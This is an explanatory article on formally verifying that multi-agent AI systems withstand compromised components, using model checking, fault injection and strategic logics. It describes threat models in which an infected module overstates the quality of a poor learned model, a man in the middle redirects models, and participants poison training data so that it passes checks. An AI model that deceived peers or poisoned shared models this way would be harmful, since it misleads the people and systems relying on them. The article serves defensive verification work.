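# Verifying that multi-agent AI systems withstand compromised components

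## Multi-agent AI systems, compromised components and model checking

A multi-agent AI system consists of AI components that keep their own state, make their own choices and affect one another. Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that it does what it should. This is harder when some components have failed or an attacker controls them.

One example comes from Social Explainable AI, a research programme that gives each person a personal AI module to act as a proxy. Each module gathers data and trains a model on it. *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) describes a procedure in which the modules form a ring and each passes its model to the next. The receiver accepts or rejects the model according to its quality, and merges what it accepts with its own. If malicious software infects one module in a ring of five,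 that module can pass on a poor model and report a high quality for it. Its neighbour then accepts the model and later passes the merged result to the next module. Whether the other four can still end up with good models depends on the details of the exchange, and few people could work out the answer by reading the rules.

The ring fits the usual definition of a multi-agent system, which *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives as multiple autonomous components interacting in a shared environment. It is also decentralised, because no single machine holds all the data or directs the training. Kurpiewski and colleagues point out that keeping ever more sensitive data in one place raises problems of privacy and trust, and that local rules on data ownership may make it unfeasible. The same problems apply to having a central inspector check every module before letting it take part.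 The inspector would need access to data that the design deliberately keeps apart, and an attacker who compromised the inspector could undermine the rest of the system. Even full access might not be enough to rule out compromised modules, since large neural networks are opaque to experts and a module can be infected after it passes inspection.

Such a system raises three separate questions: whether an attacker or a fault can compromise a component, whether the remaining components can still achieve their goals if that happens, and whether the outcome is safe for the people it affects. The first is mostly a matter for ordinary computer security. Formal verification of resistance addresses the second. It assumes a stated form of compromise and works out the consequences. A good result is relevant to safety but does not guarantee it. For example, five modules may agree on a learned model that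 no attacker has touched but that still gives users bad advice. A bad result can be more informative, because it often comes with a description of how one component can spoil the outcome for everyone.

In machine learning, "model" refers to the product of training, while in verification it refers to a mathematical description of a system's possible states and steps. Kurpiewski and colleagues use "global model" in both senses, for what the modules learn together and for the mathematical description of the whole ring. The terms *learned model* and *formal model* distinguish the two.

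### Agents, events and global states

Formal models of interacting agents are easiest to follow with an example that doesn't involve AI. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (Adobbati and Mikulski, 2025) uses a standard one in which trains share a tunnel and a controller decides which ones may enter. With a single train, there are two agents. The train has three local states (waiting, in the tunnel and away), and the controller has two (green and red). At the start, the train is waiting and the controller is green.

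Three events can change the state of the train and the controller. *Enter* takes the train from waiting into the tunnel and turns the controller from green to red. *Leave* takes the train from the tunnel to away and turns the controller back to green. *Return* takes the train from away to waiting. *Enter* and *leave* are shared events, so they happen only when both agents are ready, and both agents move at once. *Return* is local to the train and doesn't change the controller.

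A global state lists the local state of every agent. The train has three states and the controller has two, which makes six combinations, but only three can occur: train waiting and controller green, train in the tunnel and controller red, and train away and controller green. A path is a run of the whole system, written as an alternating sequence of global states and events. This system has only one path from its start, in which the train enters, leaves and returns, and repeats this cycle forever.

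More generally, each agent *i* in an asynchronous multi-agent system has a finite set of local states *Lᵢ*, an initial state, a set of events *Evtᵢ*, a rule for which events are available in each local state, and a function *Tᵢ* that determines its next local state. A global state is a tuple (*l₁*, …, *lₙ*) of the agents' local states. An event *e* can happen when every agent with *e* in its set is in a local state that makes *e* available. Each of those agents then moves to the local state given by its *Tᵢ*, and the other agents' states don't change. "Asynchronous" means that the agents have no common clock and act when an event becomes available, in no fixed order.

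Kurpiewski and colleagues describe their AI modules in this way, with events for gathering data, training and sharing. Their formal model contains no neural network. It represents learning only with a counter for the amount of data and a small number for the quality of the learned model. This omits most of what a machine-learning engineer would care about but keeps the interaction between modules. *AgentVerify*, a method that *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes, applies a similar abstraction to agents built on large language models. It treats the language model as an oracle whose answer the formal model does not determine, and places it inside a finite machine that represents the surrounding software. The analysis covers every answer the formal model allows, so nobody has to predict which one the language model will give.

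The number of combined states grows quickly as trains are added. With a second train, the controller needs three states: green, red because the first train has the tunnel, and red because the second has it. The two trains and the controller then have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of states, of which eight can occur. The system can also follow more than one path, since either train may go first.

In general, each additional agent multiplies the number of combinations of local states. If every agent has 10 local states, *n* agents have up to 10ⁿ global states, which is a thousand for three agents and ten billion for ten. Shared events rule out many combinations, but the number that remain still multiplies with each agent. Ten trains and a controller have 649,539 combinations. Only 6,144 of them can occur, but each additional train more than doubles that number. Researchers call this growth state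 explosion. In one attack scenario for the AI modules, Kurpiewski and colleagues counted 886 global states with two agents and about 94 million with five. With six, their computation did not finish within its eight-hour limit.

### Always, eventually and on every path

Checking a formal model requires a precise statement of what the system should do. Temporal logic, a language for describing change over time, expresses such statements with a few operators. "Always" (written G) means that a condition holds in every state along a path, and "eventually" (written F) means that it holds in at least one. Because a system can usually follow many paths, two more operators specify whether the property must hold on every path (A) or on some path (E).

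For two trains, the basic requirement is AG ¬(tunnel₁ ∧ tunnel₂), which means that on every path, the trains are never both in the tunnel. AF tunnel₁ means that the first train will eventually enter the tunnel, whereas EF tunnel₁ means only that it might. The difference matters a good deal once an attacker can influence which path the system takes. The operators can also be nested, as in AG EF start, an example from *Model Checking*, the 2009 Turing Lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis. It means that whatever has happened so far, the system can still return to the starting condition.

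Engineers often sort such requirements into safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. "Safety" in this technical sense is much narrower than the safety of people. For the ring of AI modules, a safety property might be that no honest module (one that follows the protocol, the agreed rules of the exchange) ever replaces its learned model with a worse one. A liveness property might be that every honest module eventually reaches a given quality. Requirements about what a group of agents can achieve against opposition build on these two kinds of property but need an additional operator.

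### Model checking and counterexamples

Model checking is an automatic search that decides whether a formal model has a stated property. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Sifakis with a colleague in France, proposed it independently in the early 1980s as an alternative to writing proofs by hand, which was slow and did not scale to large programs. The user supplies the model and states the property as a temporal formula. If the model does not have the property, most tools produce a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates it.

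For example, to check AF tunnel₁, the checker first marks every global state in which the first train is in the tunnel. It then marks any state whose possible next states are all marked, and repeats this until a round marks no new states. The marked states are then exactly those from which the train is certain to enter the tunnel. With one train and its controller, the first round marks the state with the train in the tunnel, the second adds the waiting state, and the third adds the away state. The starting state is marked, so the formula holds.

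With two trains, the property no longer holds. The first round marks two of the eight states, those with the first train in the tunnel and the second either waiting or away. Every other state has at least one unmarked next state, so the search stops and the starting state stays unmarked. The counterexample is a loop in which the second train enters, leaves and returns while the first waits. All the agents in this run are honest, and the failure occurs because the rules don't require the controller to let the trains take turns.

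The requirement that the trains never meet in the tunnel holds in all eight states. But if the second train is compromised and can enter without the controller's participation, it can follow the first train into the tunnel and violate the requirement after two events. A proof about honest agents therefore no longer applies once one of them stops following the rules, unless the formal model includes what that agent may now do.

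How the agents interact also affects what the controller can guarantee. Adobbati and Mikulski compare the version with shared events to one in which agents only read each other's states, so a train looks at the signal and the controller looks at where the trains are. The trains still never meet in this second version, but a fast train with permission can go through the tunnel repeatedly before the controller withdraws that permission. The other train's turn therefore depends on the first one's cooperation. With shared events, the controller alone can ensure that both trains get through, which is a good reason to prefer that version if trains might be compromised.

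Search time is proportional to the number of states and transitions and to the length of the formula, at least for the logic in which A or E stands directly before each G or F. The main obstacle is therefore usually the size of the formal model. Researchers have found several ways around this. Symbolic methods represent large sets of states compactly instead of listing them, and Emerson and colleagues report that refined versions have handled systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states. Partial order reduction avoids checking every order of events that do not interfere with each other. If both trains are away, they can return in either order with the same result, so a checker can often follow one order and skip the other.

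Abstraction replaces the formal model with a smaller one that omits detail. If every step of the original has a counterpart in the smaller model, a property that holds on every path of the smaller model also holds in the original. A counterexample in the smaller model may exist only because detail was omitted, so the tool has to replay it on the original.

Model checking does not scale this well for every kind of system. The 10¹²⁰ figure reflects regularities in the systems checked, which are common in circuits and protocols. For voting procedures, where agents know only part of what is going on, Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues (2021) wrote in *STV+Reductions* that state explosion prevented the verification of anything but toy examples.

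### How verification differs from testing

Testing executes the real software on selected or random inputs, so it covers only a sample of the possible runs. Model checking covers all the runs of a formal model, including those that nobody would think to try.

Amazon used model checking to find a fault in DynamoDB, a data store that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), the engineer who designed its fault-tolerance mechanisms had already tested them on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, stressed the system for long periods on real hardware, and written informal proofs. He then described the design in TLA+, a formal specification language, and ran a model checker on ten machines. The checker found that the system could lose data if failures and recovery steps interleaved with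 other processing in a particular order. The shortest run that showed the fault had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it.

Sampling misses such things because there are so many possible runs. As a rough calculation, if each of 35 steps were an even choice between two events, a random test would hit one particular run about once in 34 billion attempts. The Amazon engineers reject the hope that accidental faults will never produce so rare a run at the scale on which they operate. Relying on rarity is even less justified against an attacker who controls some of the choices and can steer towards that run. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, argues that having several agents strengthens the case for exhaustive analysis. His example is a protocol for managing energy use, in which model checking exposed weaknesses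 that arise when some participants behave selfishly.

Testing has one clear advantage over model checking, which is that it examines the actual system. Model checking generally verifies a finite formal model instead, as Mycroft explains in *Hoare Logic and Model Checking*. The result applies to the actual system only if the formal model is faithful, and Emerson and colleagues note that faithful models are fairly straightforward to generate for hardware but harder for software. The problem is worse still for language-model agents, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists verification over inaccurate formal models among the weak points of current practice.

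A system can also fail when every component follows its rules. For example, a brief slowdown can make clients repeat their requests, which adds load and slows the servers further until the service is useless. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) notes that such behaviour does not fit neatly under safety or liveness, the usual kinds of property, and that AWS engineers increasingly study it by simulation.

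## How a formal model represents a compromised component

To check a system with a compromised component, the modeller has to list the ways that component may deviate from its protocol. A proof then covers only those deviations.

### From crashes to Byzantine behaviour

Deviations are easiest to order by how much they allow an agent to do. An agent that crashes follows the protocol up to some point and then stops. An agent with an omission fault may skip some steps, such as sending a message, and carry out the rest. A wrong-value fault also lets the agent send incorrect content. For example, an AI module might report a quality of 2 for a learned model whose quality is 0. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including reporting 2 to one neighbour and 0 to another.

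Avizienis et al. (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, use "Byzantine" only for inconsistent failures, where some users of a service may see a failure while others see nothing wrong. Most work on distributed systems uses the word more broadly. In *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019), a Byzantine agent can break its protocol, observe events that never happened and have false memories of its own actions. The formal model represents a faulty action as a pair of what the agent did and what it recorded. For example, a module could send its neighbour a poor learned model and record that it sent a good one, or send something and record nothing. *Communication Modalities* (2024), which uses the same framework, explains that the environment falsifies events, actions or messages and writes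 the fakes into the agent's local state, so an agent can be wrong about itself as well as about others.

Each kind of deviation includes the previous one, if a missing message counts as one possible wrong value. A crash, for example, is an omission fault that skips every step after a certain point. Kuznets and colleagues obtain crash and omission faults by restricting which faulty events an agent can have. So if a property holds on every path when an agent is Byzantine, it also holds when that agent can only crash. The reverse is not true. Assuming Byzantine faults is not always best, because a system can fail against a Byzantine agent and still be adequate if it will only ever face crashes. The additional behaviours also enlarge the formal model.

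### Errors and attacks

Avizienis et al. classify faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault arises in development or in use, whether its cause is natural or human, and whether anyone intended harm. This gives 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Their examples include cosmic rays that disturb hardware and a person who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that let software bypass its security. Although these causes differ, both can change a stored 0 to a 1, so a formal model represents them with the same additional transition.

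Kuznets and colleagues also model error and malice the same way. They leave the agent's protocol unchanged and attribute the deviation to the environment, whether the agent malfunctions because something outside its control interferes or maliciously pretends to follow the protocol while doing something else.

When the additional choices represent an error, they happen by chance, and an engineer may be able to estimate how likely each one is, but when they represent an attack, an opponent makes them. Suppose a faulty signal occasionally shows green while a train is in the tunnel. If this happens at random, two trains will meet only if another train is waiting at that moment, and the operator might decide that the risk is small enough. An attacker who controls the signal can wait until a second train arrives before turning it green.

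A check of every path has the same result for both, because a single bad path violates the property, however unlikely that path is. The distinction matters for requirements that involve probabilities or concern what a group of agents can enforce, so for these the modeller has to specify who or what makes each choice.

### Extending an agent with faults

A formal model can represent a compromised component by keeping the agent's original description and adding faulty behaviour to it. In *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009) automated this for MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. Their method, fault injection, starts from a formal model of a correct system and one variable in it that can be 0 or 1, then makes two changes.

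The first change is to add an agent, the fault injector, which has two actions, *inject* and *don't inject*. The injector is either faulty or not for the whole run. A faulty injector chooses between the two actions at every step, while a non-faulty one can only choose *don't inject*.

The second change is to the rules that update the variable. The original rules apply only when the injector's action is *don't inject*, and new rules apply when it is *inject*. An inversion fault turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, a stuck-at fault keeps the variable at its current value, and a random fault sets it to either value. The user names the file, the agent, the variable and the type of fault, and a compiler rewrites the model. When Ezekiel and Lomuscio inverted a variable in a simple message protocol, the receiver could acknowledge a message that had never arrived.

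*Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) builds the faults into an agent template, a description that can generate any number of identical agents. The faults apply to Boolean variables (true or false), integers, and enumerated variables, which take one of a list of named values. Suppose, for example, that an AI module completes a training step that should change a Boolean variable, *ready*, from false to true, raise the quality of the learned model from 1 to 2, and change its status from incomplete to complete. The table shows what happens to each variable under each fault.

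| Variable and correct change | Fault | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ready*: false to true | Invert | Take the opposite of the old value | True |
| | Random | Take either value | True or false |
| | Stuck | Keep the old value | False |
| *Quality*: 1 to 2 | Ramp down | Subtract 1 from the old value, but not below 0 | 0 |
| | Ramp up | Add 1 to the old value, up to a maximum | 2 |
| | Stuck | Keep the old value | 1 |
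| *Status*: incomplete to complete | Replace "incomplete" with "overtrained" | Applies only if the old value is "incomplete" | Overtrained |
| | Update to "overtrained" | Applies whatever the old value is | Overtrained |
| | Stuck at "incomplete" | Applies only if the old value is "incomplete" | Incomplete |

The invert and ramp-up faults happen to give the correct result, because they start from the old value and change it the same way the correct step would have. An injected fault therefore doesn't always cause an error. Each fault affects only one variable, so if *quality* gets stuck, *ready* and *status* still change as they should.

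Two flags track an agent's faults. *Faulty* records whether the agent may ever have a fault, which the agent chooses permanently at the start. *Injected* is true if a fault occurred in the latest step and false if that step was correct. The flags allow requirements that apply only to some runs, such as those in which no agent is faulty. An agent whose *faulty* flag is true may still never have a fault, so the extended template keeps every behaviour of the original.

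These faults come from safety analysis, the study of how equipment fails, and they suit errors better than attacks. They change the values of an agent's variables but not its protocol, the rules for choosing actions, so an agent with a corrupted variable still does what the protocol allows for that value. Ezekiel and Lomuscio left faults in the protocol itself to future work. An attacker can also change how an agent acts on accurate values. For example, a malicious module could keep an accurate record of its quality but report a different number to its neighbour. Fault injection could represent this only if the formal model had a separate variable for the reported quality.

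### Adding an attacker to the network

A second approach, which comes from the study of security protocols, leaves the existing agents unchanged and adds one that interferes with their messages. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, observed that public-key encryption usually protects messages from an eavesdropper who only listens, but that a badly designed protocol might not withstand a saboteur who alters messages or impersonates another user. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) pointed out that the saboteur may also be a legitimate user, who can start exchanges with others and use their replies. Such a user might read a protected message without breaking the encryption.

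For example, suppose Alice encrypts a secret with Bob's public key and sends it to him with her name attached. The protocol tells Bob to confirm receipt by encrypting the same secret with the sender's public key and returning it. An attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it. Bob decrypts the secret, encrypts it with the attacker's public key and returns it. The attacker can now read the secret without having broken the encryption, even though Bob followed the protocol.

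*The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes the standard version of this opponent, the Dolev-Yao attacker. Every message between honest participants passes through the attacker, who can read, alter or redirect it. Encryption is treated as a black box, so the attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key. New messages can contain only keys and messages that the attacker already has.

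According to the same text, this attacker is much stronger than those in typical work on Byzantine agreement, where a group has to agree even though some members are Byzantine. Honest agents in that work can usually still communicate with each other, but a Dolev-Yao attacker can cut them off completely, so no protocol can guarantee that they will eventually agree. This makes the attacker more useful for checking safety properties, such as whether a secret stays secret, than for checking liveness properties. The Dolev-Yao attacker is more limited in another respect, because honest participants remain honest, whereas Byzantine agents are members of the group.

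Kurpiewski and colleagues add a man in the middle to their ring of AI modules, as an extra agent that gathers no data and does no training. It is far weaker than a Dolev-Yao attacker. It has one location and one stored number, the quality of the last learned model it intercepted. Its only events are taking a learned model from an honest module and passing one on. It can't change the models it passes on, but it can send a poor one to a module that should have received a better one.

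### Replacing an agent

A modeller can also replace an agent's description with a different one. Kurpiewski and colleagues do this for the infected module that overstates its quality, which they call an impersonator. It skips data gathering and training but takes its usual turn in the exchange. In *Scalable Verification of Social Explainable AI by Variable Abstraction*, Jamroga, Kim and Kurpiewski (2024) use a similar impersonator that can forge a learned model of any quality before each transfer. They acknowledge that modelling the impersonator and the man in the middle is not a complete threat analysis.

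Whether a model replaces an agent or extends it affects what a result means. An agent modeled as faulty may never have a fault, and an attacker on the network may never interfere. Every run that was possible without the attacker is therefore still possible with it, as Jamroga and colleagues note for the man in the middle. If *R* is the set of runs without the attacker and *R′* the set with it, then *R* ⊆ *R′*, so a property that holds on every run in *R′* also holds on every run in *R*.

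Adding an attacker who may abstain can break a property of the form "on every path", but it cannot make a violated one hold. So there is no need to check the honest system separately if the property holds with the attacker present, or to check the system with the attacker if the honest system already violates the property.

The argument works only for properties that use A ("on every path") and no other path operator. For E ("on some path"), the argument is reversed, since an attacker may create a path to a state that honest agents could never reach. A property that combines the two, such as AG EF start, could change from true to false or from false to true.

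Replacing an agent can remove some of the original runs, and then the argument fails. In the train example with two honest trains, AF tunnel₁ is false because of the loop that keeps the first train waiting. If the second train is replaced with a broken one that never moves from its waiting position, the only possible event at the start is for the first train to enter the tunnel, so AF tunnel₁ becomes true. Anyone who checked only this system would wrongly conclude that the first train is guaranteed to enter the tunnel eventually. If the second train were instead extended so that it might break down, the original loop would remain and the property would still be false.

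An honest AI module may overtrain its learned model, so the requirement that the module never overtrains is false. The requirement becomes true if an impersonator replaces the module, because the impersonator never trains.

Properties of the other modules still hold after an impersonator replaces the honest module if the impersonator can send its neighbours everything the honest module could have sent, at the same points in the exchange. An impersonator that can forge any quality comes close to meeting this condition, at least if quality is all that the formal model records about a learned model, but one that could send only the worst quality would not.

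The requirement may also change. One property that Jamroga and colleagues check concerns the average quality across all modules. When there is an impersonator, they exclude the impersonator from the average, so the results with and without it concern slightly different properties.

### What the attacker sees, remembers and wants

A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows and is trying to achieve. These details matter when checking whether the attacker has a strategy, meaning a rule for choosing events that achieves the attacker's goal whatever the other components do. They don't affect a check of every path, which already includes every sequence of choices the attacker could make, even those that would require a lucky guess.

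Formal models differ in how much information they give a compromised component. Kurpiewski and colleagues let each agent in a strategy choose events based only on its own local state. At the other extreme, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, give Byzantine workers access to everything that passes between the honest workers and the central server. Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, study agents who try to lead a network to a false conclusion without knowing which conclusion is true, both with and without information about the network model. An attacker can ignore extra information, so a system that resists a well-informed attacker also resists one with the same powers who knows less.

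Kurpiewski and colleagues also assume that strategies are memoryless, so an agent in the same local state always has the same choices. The man in the middle remembers only the quality of the last learned model it intercepted. If it intercepts two of equal quality, it can't plan to pass on the first and hold back the second. An attacker with a longer memory could, so showing that no memoryless attack exists doesn't rule out an attack that uses memory. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) allows strategies that depend on everything that has happened so far.

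**Rationality.** Brice and colleagues assume that attackers are malicious but won't harm themselves, whereas most threat models assume that an attacker will do anything to cause harm. They study exchange protocols, in which each agent has a set of outcomes that wrong it, such as sending an item and receiving nothing in return. An alliance of agents has an attack if it can act in a way that wrongs at least one outsider and none of its own members while everyone else follows the protocol. A protocol is safe if no alliance has an attack.

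In one of their examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie exchange items indefinitely, and each acts as an intermediary for the other two. Charlie could help Alice take an item from Bob and send nothing back. Bob would then refuse to trade with either of them again. Alice would still be satisfied, but Charlie would have gained nothing and could no longer trade with Bob. This outcome wrongs Charlie, so it is not an attack by their definition. Under the usual definition of fairness, which applies to every possible run, no protocol for this exchange could succeed without a trusted third party.

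The communication network is also an agent in the formal model. No outcome counts as a wrong against the network, so it may join any alliance. It must eventually deliver every message, unlike a Dolev-Yao attacker, which can drop messages.

Some protocols that would otherwise fail are provably safe under this approach, but the proof depends on an accurate account of what each agent wants. If someone outside the system offered Charlie more than the trade with Bob was worth, Charlie would have a good reason to help Alice. The approach also doesn't model errors well, because a malfunctioning module may harm itself as readily as anyone else.

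**Coordination.** When several agents are compromised, they may act separately or together. Two coordinated modules can report the same wrong value every time, which modules that fail at random will seldom do. Kurpiewski and colleagues use strategies that let a group agree on a plan in advance, but each member then acts on its own local state. The Byzantine workers that Boudou and colleagues study can collude and see the same traffic. Brice and colleagues consider every possible alliance, so the modeller doesn't have to guess which agents might cooperate.

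In both fault-injection methods, each run begins with a choice of which agents may ever be faulty. A faulty agent can behave correctly for any length of time, so in some runs an agent works for a thousand steps and then goes wrong. Kuznets and colleagues instead let agents become faulty at any point in a run, up to a total of *f* agents. If the faulty events in a round would take the total above *f*, their model removes those events.

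None of these methods represents one compromised agent infecting another. To represent this, the modeller would need to add an event in which a compromised agent compromises its neighbour. The number of compromised agents would then depend on the run, so the modeller could no longer assume a limit on it.

### A module that follows the protocol on poisoned data

A module can gather data, train on it and share the result exactly as the protocol requires, even if someone has tampered with the data. Such a module seems honest, but it may do as much damage as an infected one.

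Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, describe data poisoning carried out by the participant itself, which invents a dataset but performs every other operation as expected. In a gradient attack, by contrast, the participant sends false updates during training. Data poisoning is harder to detect because the participant can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every calculation was correct. On subjects without a clear right answer, such as which posts a platform should remove, the participant can also claim that the data reflect a sincere opinion. The researchers warn that excluding such data as outliers may mean ignoring a minority's views.

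A module that trains on false data and shares the result may or may not count as compromised, depending on what the protocol covers. If the protocol covers only training and sharing, the module follows it. If the protocol also requires the data to be genuine, a participant who invents data breaks it. A module whose data an outsider has secretly altered is harder to classify, because the module itself has done nothing differently.

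A formal model may be unable to represent a compromised component. Kurpiewski and colleagues' model of a ring records only the amount of data, so after the same training, a module with poisoned data gets the same quality as one with good data. No state in the model corresponds to poisoning, so a proof about the ring can't account for it.

One solution is to add a wrong-value fault and a second variable to the module, so that the formal model records true quality separately from apparent quality. For example, the apparent quality might be 2 and the true quality 0. The module would then look much like an impersonator to its neighbours. Another solution is to keep the module honest and add an attacker outside it who supplies the data. This suits cases where an outsider is to blame, and it lets one attacker affect several modules at once.

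Poisoning is a restricted form of Byzantine behaviour. As Boudou and colleagues define the terms, poisoned workers follow the algorithm on a dataset fixed before training, whereas Byzantine workers can watch the others and change what they send in response. A Byzantine worker could send everything that a poisoned worker sends, but not the other way round. How much this difference matters depends on what one measures. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, poisoning can steer a shared learned model to the same target as a gradient attack that settles down over time. Boudou and colleagues prove that Byzantine workers can do strictly more damage to a learned model's performance on new data than poisoned workers can.

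A guarantee against Byzantine agents covers modules with poisoned data, provided those modules count toward the limit on compromised agents. If a system tolerates two Byzantine modules and an attacker has poisoned the data of three, the guarantee doesn't apply, even if all three pass every check that they are following the protocol.

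## What it means for a system to resist an attack

After adding a compromised component to a formal model, the modeller must state what the rest of the system should achieve. "Resistance" can mean that the system behaves as it would have without the attack, that it misbehaves for a while and then recovers, or that it stays safe only if its honest agents make the right choices. Proving one of these does not prove the others, so the exact formula matters as much as the threat model.

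### Tolerance and recovery

Ezekiel and Lomuscio propose six formulas to go with their fault-injection method. Each specifies how far faults may disturb a property φ of the correct system. The formulas use two conditions: *fault* is true throughout any run in which faults may occur, and *injected* is true only at a step where one occurs.

They tried the formulas on the bit-transmission protocol, in which a sender has to get a single bit (0 or 1) to a receiver over a channel that can lose messages in either direction. The sender keeps sending the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, and then stops. The receiver stays silent until it has the bit, and then sends acknowledgements continuously. The property φ is that if the sender has an acknowledgement, then the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. The model checker MCMAS confirmed that the correct protocol always has this property.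 Ezekiel and Lomuscio then injected the fault that makes the receiver acknowledge a bit it never received, and obtained these results:

| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AG φ | φ always holds, whatever faults occur | False |
| AG(¬fault → φ) | φ always holds in runs without faults | True |
| AG(¬injected → φ) | φ holds at every step where no fault is occurring | False |
| ¬E(¬injected U (injected ∧ ¬AG φ)) | From the first fault onwards, φ always holds (U means "until") | False |
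| AG(injected → EF φ) | After any fault, the system may recover φ | False |
| AG(injected → AF φ) | After any fault, the system must recover φ | False |

AG φ fails because a false acknowledgement can reach the sender. AG(¬injected → φ) fails because the false acknowledgement can arrive after the fault has ended. Both recovery formulas fail because the sender stops sending once it receives an acknowledgement, so no later message can correct the error.

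The one positive result is harder to explain. In this formal model, an agent knows something if it is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent. A sender that can't tell whether the receiver is faulty should therefore not know that an acknowledgement is genuine, even in a run without faults, so AG(¬fault → φ) should be false. However, the reported results all fit a simpler property, that if the sender has an acknowledgement, the bit has arrived.

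The recovery formulas can also be true when the property later fails permanently, because "eventually" includes the present. For example, if the fault can occur only once, before the bit arrives, the plainer property still holds at that step because the sender has no acknowledgement yet. Both recovery formulas are therefore true, but the false acknowledgement may arrive soon afterwards, and the property then fails for good. A stricter formula, AG(injected → AF AG φ), is false in this case because it requires φ to hold permanently from some point on.

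The appropriate formula depends on the harm. If an AI module briefly has a poor learned model, recovery may be enough. If an attacker obtains a secret, recovery cannot undo the disclosure, so only AG φ is adequate.

### What a group of agents can enforce

All six formulas use A ("on every path") and E ("on some path"), which treat every choice in the system alike. A requires a property to hold even if the honest agents, as well as the attacker, make the worst possible choices, while E requires only that everyone, including the attacker, could bring it about by cooperating. Most questions about resistance fall between these extremes because the honest agents will try to choose well and the attacker will try to stop them.

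*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced an operator for such cases. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that enforces ψ, whatever the others do. (Inside these brackets, A stands for a group, not for "on every path".) The resulting logic, ATL, combines this operator with G and F, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe means that the group can keep the system safe forever.

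The definition describes a game between a protagonist, who makes the choices of everyone in the group, and an antagonist, who makes all other choices. In each round the protagonist chooses first, the antagonist responds, and their combined choices determine the next state. The formula is true if the protagonist can play so that every possible run satisfies ψ.

A strategy *fₐ* for agent *a* assigns one of that agent's available moves to every finite sequence of states. Let *F* contain one such strategy for each member of a group *A*, and let *out*(*q*, *F*) be the set of runs from state *q* that can occur when the members follow their strategies. Then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ holds at *q* if there is some *F* for which every run in *out*(*q*, *F*) satisfies ψ. The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on every path" if *A* is empty and "on some path" if *A* contains every agent.

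Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a protocol for processors that share memory, in which no processor should ever permanently lose access. Engineers had checked the formula AG(EF read ∧ EF write), which means that the processors can always cooperate so that a given processor *a* eventually reads and writes. The ATL version, AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write), means that *a* can always secure access whatever the other processors do. If one of the others might be compromised, the original formula is not enough, because it can hold even when that processor is able to block *a*'s access.

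An agent that can enforce a result on its own can still do so as part of a larger system, because the proof already allowed for anything its surroundings might do. An EF property may no longer hold in the larger system, since the new components may not cooperate.

Guarantees that something good will happen often depend on further assumptions. In another of their examples, a train asks to enter a railway crossing, and a controller can grant, refuse or delay the request. The controller can keep the train out by itself, but bringing the train in takes both of them. The controller can't force the train to enter, and the train can't get in alone because the controller may refuse every time.

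Whether the train can get in can depend on which fairness assumption is made about the controller. Under strong fairness, a controller that keeps receiving requests must eventually grant one, so the train can get in by continuing to ask. Weak fairness only forbids the controller from leaving a request pending forever. The controller can satisfy this by promptly refusing every request, so the train may never enter. Either assumption may be reasonable for an honest controller, but a compromised one need not satisfy either.

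### Three claims about resistance

Suppose that every agent is either honest or compromised. Let H be the group of honest agents and C the group of compromised ones, all under one attacker's control, and let *harm* be true in the states that the system should avoid. With the attacker included in the formal model, at least three claims could pass for resistance:

| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Harm is impossible | AG ¬harm |
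| The honest agents can prevent harm | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬harm |
| The attacker cannot force harm | ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F harm |

If harm is impossible, the honest agents can prevent it with any strategy. If they can prevent it, the attacker can't force it. Otherwise, the honest agents would have a strategy that always avoids harm and the attacker would have one that always causes it. If both sides followed their strategies, the run would have to reach harm and also never reach it, which is a contradiction.

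This argument assumes that some run is compatible with both strategies. Such a run always exists in the formal models of Alur and colleagues, because every agent has at least one move in every state and every combination of moves leads to a next state. The assumption can fail in models with shared events, which need several agents at once. Two agents may each insist on a different shared event, and then nothing happens. If only infinite runs count, no run remains on which either strategy could fail, so each strategy trivially counts as enforcing any goal. The modeller can avoid this by adding an idle step for such situations.

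Neither implication works in reverse. In the railway example, if *harm* means that the train is in the crossing, the controller can prevent harm by refusing every request, but harm is still possible because the rules also allow the controller to grant one. So a proof that honest agents can prevent harm does not show that they will. To guarantee that they will, the designers would have to write the successful strategy into the protocol, which would make harm impossible in the revised system.

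A controller that refuses every train is safe but useless, so the requirement should usually include the system's purpose. Both goals have to be under the same ⟨⟨H⟩⟩, as in ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(G ¬harm ∧ F done). If ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬harm and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F done are proved separately, the strategy that keeps the system safe may be different from the one that gets the work done. ATL*, an extension of the logic, allows the combined formula.

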